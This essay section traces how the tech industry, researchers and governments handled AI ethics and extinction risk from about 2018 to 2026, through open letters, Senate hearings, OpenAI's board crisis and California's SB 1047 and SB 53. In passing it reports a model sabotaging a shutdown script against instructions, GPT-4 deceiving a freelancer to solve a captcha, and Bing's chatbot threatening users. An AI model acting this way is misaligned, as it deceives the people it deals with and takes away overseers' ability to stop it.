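Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, made a more detailed case in The Intercept. Ochigame argued that technology companies could accept voluntary principles, or laws that required technical adjustments, but not laws that banned a product. In Ochigame's view, talk of "fairness" suited the companies because it shifted the question from whether to use a technology to how to build it. San Francisco and several other cities had banned their own officials from using facial recognition, while Microsoft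 was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias.

Ochigame's other main example was the Partnership on AI, a group that Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 it drafted advice for California on software that predicts which defendants are safe to release. The draft mostly discussed how to use such software responsibly, but Ochigame and three colleagues thought courts shouldn't use it at all.

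The Partnership denied being a lobbying organisation, and its director told Congress that it was simply a resource for policymakers. It changed the draft after criticism, adding that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone. Google called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

The companies were heavily involved in the field. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked at workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, from 2015 to 2019. All but one had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to a big technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, whose organisers included the heads of AI at four big banks. Google had also sponsored all three meetings of the main conference on fairness in computing, now called FAccT.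 But Abdalla and Abdalla said they couldn't prove the companies meant to influence anyone. They compared the companies with the tobacco industry, whose intentions became public only because of lawsuits.

A better test of sincerity is whether a company gave anything up, and some did. Google let a military contract lapse. In June 2020, during the protests over racism in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would temporarily stop selling the technology to the police. But these companies acted under heavy pressure from staff or the public, and it isn't clear how much they would have done without it. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that after the staff protest, Google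 shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise.

### Stochastic parrots

The biggest test of how much criticism a company would accept from its own ethics team came in late 2020. Gebru and Mitchell had written a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, her student Angelina McMillan-Major and several other Google researchers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was about large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. Google already used one of these models, BERT, in its search engine.

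The paper objected that training the models used a lot of energy, and that the people most exposed to climate change were among the least likely to benefit. It also objected that the training text came largely from the internet and overrepresented the people who write there. For example, the developers of one well-known model had chosen web pages by following links from Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. The paper argued that such a large collection could not be properly checked for prejudice. Finally, it argued that a language model chooses words according to how often they occur together, without reference to their meaning, which is why the title called it a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). The paper warned that readers would be tempted to see understanding that wasn't there, and might believe fluent text that was false or bigoted.

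In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She and Google agree on this but dispute whether she then resigned.

Gebru said managers wouldn't tell her who had objected to the paper or let her respond properly. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper and how, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google couldn't meet them. She also complained to a group of colleagues by email that the company silenced people like her and that its diversity efforts were a waste of their time. At the start of December, while she was on holiday, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and that Google had fired her.

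Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the conference deadline, though the company required two weeks. He said it ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that Google couldn't meet Gebru's conditions for staying and was respecting her decision to leave.

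Dean's scientific objection had some merit. One of the paper's most striking energy figures came from an earlier study, and researchers from Google and Berkeley argued in 2021 that this study had overestimated the emissions by a factor of about 88. But authors usually address such criticism by revising the paper, and colleagues said Google's internal reviews normally checked for confidential information, not for gaps in the literature. Abdalla and Abdalla also cite leaked documents in which Google's public relations staff told scientists to "strike a positive tone". The paper's subject probably mattered more than its missing references, though only the people involved in the decision could confirm that.

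Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter supporting Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that her departure had made some employees doubt their place at the company, but did not say that Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Other companies later cut their ethics teams.

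### Did attention move?

In public debate, at least, the industry's worries about AI probably shifted from extinction to bias during these years. Musk and Altman had made headlines in 2014 and 2015 by warning that AI might destroy humanity, and by 2018 companies were announcing fairness tools.

The idea that concern about bias replaced concern about extinction fits the companies much less well. Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Amazon produced many of the principles and tools, but their leaders had never shown much concern about extinction. OpenAI and DeepMind, where that concern was strongest, kept working on the risk. In 2017 their safety researchers jointly published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, so that nobody had to write its goal as a formula. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with another careful project and start helping it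 if that project came close to building human-level AI first.

In December 2020, the month of Gebru's exit, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. He, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its direction, and wanted a company that put safety at the centre of its work on large models. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had spent years funding work on existential risk, led their first investment round, which raised $124 million. The people most worried about catastrophe therefore had more money and staff in 2021 than in 2016, and were also building another frontier company.

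The available counts suggest that both AI ethics and existential risk research grew. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that FAccT accepted about ten times as many submissions in 2022 as in 2018. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that around 400 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI in 2022, while a few years earlier the field had consisted of some very small nonprofits and a handful of company researchers. These figures measure different things, so they can't show which field grew faster, and a field can grow while its share of attention falls. But they make it hard to argue that safety research shrank to make room for ethics. AI researchers in general don't seem to have become less worried either. The median answer in AI Impacts' surveys was no lower in 2023 than in 2016.

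Funding didn't obviously shift from catastrophic risk to ethics either. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, out of concern about catastrophic risk, gave OpenAI $30 million. That year other donors set up a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and one of OpenAI's original backers, was one of the main contributors.

A second community had grown up beside the first, and the two had little to do with each other. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), analysed more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Their data start too late to show how the split began, but they are more consistent with two separate groups than with researchers moving from work on extinction to work on bias.

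Work on controlling future AI systems overlapped with work on present-day harms, especially once language models improved. When OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019, it cited present-day harms such as fake news and spam. In January 2022 its alignment researchers published InstructGPT, which used human feedback to make a language model follow instructions. They saw this partly as practice for controlling much more capable systems, but they also tested the model for toxic language and bias, and found a small improvement in toxicity and none in bias. OpenAI used much the same method to build ChatGPT, which it released that November.

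## Extinction warnings reach governments, November 2022 to November 2023

In 2015, people who warned about extinction had to ask the public to imagine a machine that didn't exist. ChatGPT gave the public an AI system they could try, and it had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release, according to Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). In February 2023 Microsoft added a similar chatbot to its Bing search engine, and the chatbot threatened some users and called them liars. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. In one test before its release, GPT-4 tricked a freelancer into solving a captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out.

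This didn't threaten anyone's life, but it made two parts of the old argument easier to believe: that machines might soon match people at a wide range of tasks, and that their makers couldn't fully control them. By then the argument also had organisations behind it, so its supporters could respond quickly. The Future of Life Institute dated its call for a pause eight days after GPT-4 came out.

### Bengio and Hinton change their minds

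Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton said they had come to see AI as more dangerous than they had previously thought.

Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had known the argument for years. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject and following its reasoning. But he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, so he carried on with his work. When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and he suspected that OpenAI had mostly used more computing power and data, not any new principle. He now expected human-level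 AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told Time it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning you had been building a bomb.

Hinton left Google at the start of May, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had "acted very responsibly" (DW, *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*, 2023). He had long assumed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He now pointed out that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and a model like ChatGPT's has at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person (Hamilton, *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter*, 2023). Hinton suggested that the models might have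 a better way of learning than people do.

Many copies of one model can also run at once, and whatever one copy learns can pass to all the others, whereas a physicist needs years to teach someone quantum mechanics. Bengio made the same point by noting that human speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, while computers exchange data vastly faster. Both men therefore expected that an AI with human-level abilities would soon surpass humans.

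Hinton's account of what could go wrong after that resembled the one Yudkowsky had given a decade earlier. Hinton expected people to want AI systems that set their own subgoals. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes him predicting that such a system would "very quickly realize that getting more control is a very good subgoal". It wouldn't need to operate machinery itself if it could persuade people to do it. Hinton also worried about deliberate misuse of AI, including by governments that would build robot soldiers.

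So both men had mostly changed their estimate of how much time was left, not discovered a new argument. Their testimony is better evidence of belief than a chief executive's signature, because each described what he used to think, had spent his career on the technology and had no model to sell. But LeCun, who was at Meta, looked at the same systems and remained unconvinced. The AI Impacts surveys suggest that the typical AI researcher's views hadn't changed much either.

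### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and said governments should impose it if they didn't agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material and legal liability for harm.

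To justify this, it asked whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or outnumber and replace humanity, and whether anyone should risk "loss of control of our civilization". Its first footnote cited both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper that had preceded Gebru's exit from Google.

By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. The signers included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and a few DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Apart from Musk, the best-known head of an AI company to sign was Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which made image generators. Musk had a commercial interest in slowing OpenAI, because he had registered a new AI company, later called xAI, in March.

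The institute admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that pranksters had added fake signatures before it tightened its checks. It replied to the complaint that nobody could say what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant by saying that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy. It thought a six-month pause was too short for other countries to catch up, and guessed that the labs would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors continued.

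Sam Altman didn't accept the invitation. In April he told an audience at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE (2023)). He also said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. OpenAI may have been doing part of what the letter asked, though a private decision not to start training is much weaker than a pause that outsiders can check. Altman added that the company was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter left out. This criticism was reasonable, because connecting a model to new tools can make it more dangerous even if nobody trains a bigger one.

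Hinton rejected the pause for a different reason. He told Reuters that it was "utterly unrealistic", although he considered the risk existential and close enough to require a lot of work immediately. He said elsewhere that stopping might be rational, but that Google had to compete with Microsoft and the United States had to compete with China.

### The statement on extinction

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, deliberately kept it short because he thought a longer statement could bury the main message and people might object to small details.

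This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. So did Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Ilya Sutskever and Marian Croak, who led Google's centre for responsible AI. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and noted in their *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders had not signed.

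| | Pause letter, March | Extinction statement, May |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Signed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | No | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | No | Signed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | No | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Signed | No |
| Gary Marcus | Signed | No |
| Yann LeCun (Meta) | No | No |

Altman could sign the second document while opposing the first because signing each one meant agreeing to different things. Signatories in May accepted that AI might cause extinction and that the world should try to prevent it. They didn't have to say how likely it was, when it might happen or whether any company should change its plans. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign.

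Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and a critic of the industry, had signed the call for a pause, but The Decoder's *Existential risk* noted that he was missing from the May list. Musk was missing too, though he had been warning about extinction for years, so an absence didn't always mean disagreement.

### Altman goes to Congress

Two weeks before the extinction statement, on May 16, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, its chairman, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and other software had read in an imitation of his voice. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the official record, shows that he then listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud as harms that had already happened. His "biggest nightmare" was the loss of millions of jobs. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered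 whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

Blumenthal later quoted Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity and suggested Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about employment without correcting him. When asked for his worst fear, Altman mostly avoided specifics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress*. He said the industry could cause "significant harm to the world" and that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong".

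PBS reported that he wanted an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety rules. One rule would block models that could copy themselves and escape onto other computers, which makes little sense unless you think people could lose control of a model. He also asked for independent audits. IBM's representative, Christina Montgomery, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

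Critics suspected that Altman wanted licences because OpenAI could afford them and smaller rivals couldn't. He did say the rules should spare small companies and weaker models. But about a week later he warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the European Union's planned AI law, and withdrew the threat within days. By 2025 he was telling senators that it would be "disastrous" to make companies get government approval for their models first (Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025)). That hearing was about competition with China, and Fortune (2025) called his testimony "worlds away" from what he had said in 2023.

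In July, Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified to the Senate, and the discussion was much more about catastrophe. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks.

### What governments put in writing

That month the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release for bias and discrimination, and for the ability to hack, control physical equipment, copy themselves, or help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons. They also promised to protect unreleased models from theft, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and research privacy. Meta had therefore agreed to test for self-copying even though its leaders hadn't signed the extinction statement. But the testing promise covered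 only models more powerful than those already on the market, and there were no penalties for breaking the commitments.

Parts of President Biden's executive order of October 30 were binding. It used a Korean War-era law to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and to share their safety test results. No model known at the time had used that much computation. The threshold only triggered reporting, and companies could still train models of any size, although Freethink later described governments as having set "limits" on computing power.

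The order addressed models that could help amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or escape human control through deception. It also dealt at length with privacy, fraud, the treatment of workers, and discrimination in housing and criminal justice.

Two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They also mentioned the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions, along with bias, privacy and human rights.

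None of the three documents used the word "extinction". Officials had accepted part of the warning, mainly the risks from weapons and loss of control that they could test for, and had put it alongside the present-day harms they were already working on.

### How deep did the agreement go?

The companies didn't slow down. In May, between the two open letters, Google announced that it was training Gemini to compete with GPT-4. Anthropic and Meta released new models in July, and in September, as the proposed six-month pause would have been ending, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. Some companies did more than sign. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to alignment, and Anthropic published the first safety framework.

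Many of the industry's most powerful people never adopted the language of extinction. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected their statements. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. When an interviewer asked Tim Cook of Apple about extinction, he called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, compared the technology to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to agreeing with the warnings. He told a television interviewer in April that humanity could at some point lose control of AI.

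Signing the statement required very little. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail was a large part of the appeal for people like Altman, because the statement made their products sound powerful and committed them to nothing. In November 2023 Altman told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." This doesn't contradict his signature, since a risk can deserve attention without being likely, but it does show how little he had committed to by signing.

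The claim that the warnings were only advertising is harder to defend. Most of the signatories were academics, and the heads of the largest technology companies mostly dismissed or avoided the idea of extinction, though they too would have benefited if talking about it sold AI. Advertising may still have been part of the motive at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had to persuade investors that their technology would be enormously powerful. But an employee of one leading AI company, who had discussed the question privately with many of the people involved, said their concern was "usually" genuine. Altman's warnings also went back to 2015, when he had no AI product to sell.

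Even a signature that required little of the signer could be useful. Hendrycks's group wanted to create what it called common knowledge. An expert who fears extinction but thinks few colleagues agree may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. A public list shows such experts that others are worried too, and gives politicians something respectable to cite. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in September. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, quoted it a week before his summit, though he added that people needn't lose sleep over the risk yet. A committee of European lawmakers also responded to the March letter by calling for a global summit on AI.

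Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The European Union had been drafting its AI law since 2021, and Britain had set aside £100 million for a new AI taskforce a month before the extinction statement. ChatGPT alone might have been enough to alarm politicians. But the Bletchley summit focused on the most capable models and the catastrophes they might cause, which was much closer to the signatories' concerns than to the ones Blumenthal had listed in May. At the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before release, though the agreement was not legally binding.

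## The backlash against AI safety, November 2023 to early 2026

If Silicon Valley did stop taking AI's dangers seriously, it did so in this period. Some of its most powerful investors had never accepted the warnings of 2023. They argued that the warnings did more harm than the technology, while governments were still drafting their first responses. Within two years the United States had a president who mostly agreed with these investors, and OpenAI, whose chief executive had asked Congress to require licences for AI, was opposing much weaker rules.

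### The accelerationist case

Marc Andreessen helped to write one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he published a 7,000-word reply to people who were worried about AI. Shin (2023) quotes him as saying that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. In October he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), which endorsed "accelerationism" by name and defined it as deliberately pushing technology forward. An online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was making similar arguments, and he listed its pseudonymous founder among his "patron saints".

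Andreessen's moral argument in the manifesto is that holding AI back causes deaths it could have prevented, such as those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He called such deaths "a form of murder".

This argument depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so if the same delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these rough numbers, a year's delay saves lives overall if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Someone could therefore share all of Andreessen's hopes for AI and still want to slow it down, as long as the extra time made it safer.

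Andreessen thought AI posed no existential risk. In his June essay, *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), he wrote that AI is code that people own and control, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also considered the fear unscientific because the people who held it couldn't say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was close.

Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to Andreessen from another venture capital firm, objected that his claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive rested on many questionable assumptions. Yudkowsky's program for stacking red blocks wasn't alive either, but it still had a reason to stop people from switching it off. Parts of that argument can be tested. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even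 when instructed to allow the shutdown. Such a test can't establish that AI will cause extinction, though, and Andreessen was right that nobody had agreed on which results should make everyone stop or relax.

Andreessen's best argument was that regulation would help large AI companies at the expense of smaller ones. He compared it to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers supported because they sold alcohol illegally. He thought AI safety also had sincere believers, along with chief executives who would profit from rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, and pointed out that America's biggest banks had grown even bigger after the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Altman's request for licences, made three weeks earlier, fitted this argument rather well.

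But Andreessen also counted as a likely bootlegger anyone whose university or think tank paid them to spread alarm about AI. By that standard, an investor whose startups would gain from light regulation is also a likely bootlegger. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, followed the link to one supposed example and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns. Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen had called worried people a cult instead of answering them.

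Andreessen did agree that AI would help criminals and terrorists, and proposed to deal with them through existing laws and defensive uses of AI. The version on a16z's website ends with what he called the "single greatest risk", that China would come to dominate AI. His answer was for the West to build AI as fast as possible.

Marc Andreessen treated people who worried about extinction and people who worried about bias as one movement. His manifesto lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for a sixty-year campaign against technology. In his June essay, he wrote that concern about hate speech and misinformation had branched off from the fear of extinction and partly taken it over. In fact, the two communities had mostly developed separately. Marcus was more annoyed by the manifesto's certainty, and noted in *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism* that it cited 56 allies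 and nobody who disagreed.

The essays are evidence that people who were already unworried had begun to organise, rather than that anyone had changed their mind. Andreessen doesn't seem ever to have been worried, and in May 2026 he was still predicting that AI's long-term impact would be overwhelmingly positive, in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (Andreessen and Rogan, 2026).

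### OpenAI fires its chief executive and takes him back

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the company, and its independent directors held no shares. This was supposed to let them put OpenAI's mission ahead of its investors' interests. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. OpenAI didn't say there what he had not been candid about, and it didn't accuse him of neglecting safety.

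Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. According to Nover's *OpenAI announces next model and new safety committee*, both the staff and Microsoft, the lead investor, pressed the directors to take Altman back. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats on the board.

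In the meantime, OpenAI's directors had discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders run the combined company, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

After dozens of interviews and a review of more than 30,000 documents, the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board's decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or the pace of development. Many people had assumed that the board acted out of fear of what OpenAI was building. The firm found that the board had lost trust in Altman and was entitled to fire him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's new board commissioned the review, and the only published account of the firm's findings is the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024.

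Testimony given in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit broadly supports the finding about trust. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever had written the board a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman denied being dishonest.

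Safety was still relevant. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, one of the red flags for the board was the deployment of GPT-4 in India. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct didn't help the company create safe AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. The two explanations are related, because the board's job was to make sure that OpenAI developed AI safely, and it couldn't do that if it couldn't believe what the chief executive told it.

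The outcome looked like a defeat for safety advocates mainly because the directors lost despite having all the legal power they needed. The staff could leave for Microsoft, and the board would then have controlled very little. Toner and McCauley also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that had funded much of the early work on AI safety, and investors such as Vinod Khosla blamed the movement for the whole episode.

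The employees' letter is poor evidence of what they thought about AI risk. Many of them had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a share sale that valued it at about $86 billion. Sutskever, who had helped fire Altman, also signed the letter. He testified that he signed it to keep the company from being destroyed.

The mood in the field seemed to change over that winter. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thought "total doomerism" was baseless. But in a March 2024 post, reprinted in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, he wrote that the discussion had swung a little too far toward "everything is fine".

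### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill SB 1047. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group behind the extinction statement. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order.

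A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training such a model, protect it from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon that kills large numbers of people or a cyberattack on infrastructure that causes at least $500 million in damage. The developer would then have had to take reasonable care to prevent that harm, and couldn't have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

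If a company's tests had found that its new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the company could still have released the model after adding effective safeguards. If someone had later bypassed those safeguards and caused a disaster, a court would have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care.

The bill didn't require a licence or other government approval, so it was milder than Altman's proposal to the Senate in 2023. OpenAI opposed it anyway. In August 2024 Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should make such rules instead. Wiener replied that leaving would be pointless, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. He added that Kwon hadn't criticised a single provision.

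Google, Meta, a16z and the startup investor Y Combinator also opposed it. So did Nancy Pelosi, several other Democrats in Congress and Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher whose startup a16z had invested in. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies signed a letter in its favour, some of them publicly disagreeing with their own employers.

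Anthropic took a middle position. It asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it wasn't certain. As part of the changes, legislators dropped a proposed new state agency, and the state would no longer have been able to seek penalties until a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat.

Some of the claims against the bill were misleading. Y Combinator warned that developers could face criminal charges for failing to foresee how people would misuse their models. An early version did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but only those who knowingly lied would have committed perjury, and legislators removed the provision in August. Opponents also said the bill would crush startups, though very few startups could spend $100 million on training one model.

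The objection about open models was more serious. Meta let anyone download its models, so other people could remove the safeguards, and Meta couldn't switch off their copies. The final bill required a shutdown mechanism only for copies under the developer's control, and it shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. But removing safeguards costs far less than that, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care to prevent it. Supporters thought the law should require this. Opponents expected lawyers to tell companies to stop releasing open models.

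Both houses passed the bill easily, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, ignored smaller ones used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Taken literally, these objections mean that the bill was too narrow. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

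Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an investor's essay on why the safety debate had cooled, makes a good case against the idea that talk of AI risk was a plot to capture regulation. The biggest companies opposed SB 1047 or tried to weaken it, even though it would have hurt their open-source competitors. The essay suggests that seeing intense fears turned into a regulatory proposal probably made companies rethink. Unlike the extinction statement they had signed, which required nothing of them, the bill might have kept them from releasing a model.

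### A milder law passes

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and in 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after vetoing the first. It kept the first bill's computing threshold but dropped many of its requirements.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
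| Main targets | Models costing over $100 million to train | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| If a model is dangerous | No release while an unreasonable risk remains | No limit on release |
| Shutdown mechanism | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
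| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 53, a company can release a model it knows is dangerous, as long as it is open about the risks and follows its own plan. But the state can now fine a large company for breaking its published plan, which makes a voluntary promise enforceable. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, and Meta and OpenAI were fairly polite about it after Newsom signed it. This doesn't suggest that Meta and OpenAI had become more worried about AI risk, because the bill left out most of what they had fought in 2024.

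### Washington turns against "safety"

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Three weeks later his vice president, JD Vance, spoke in Paris at a successor to the Bletchley summit. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him dismissing "hand-wringing about safety" and warning that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Britain objected partly because the statement didn't adequately address national security, so its refusal didn't necessarily mean it opposed caution.

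That week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. Both institutes kept testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, even though they had dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute mainly retreated from work on present-day harms, whereas people usually describe a retreat from catastrophic risk.

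Kraus convincingly attributes the hostility in Washington to a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" had become a euphemism for left-wing policies on speech and race. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under Biden. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk, though it addressed some other dangers. People who worried about extinction had often stayed out of arguments about bias, but the association still hurt them politically.

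Other governments also changed their tone. In 2023 the G7 group of rich democracies drew up a voluntary code that asked companies to check for risks such as models that copy themselves. Its 2025 statement on AI didn't contain the word "safety".

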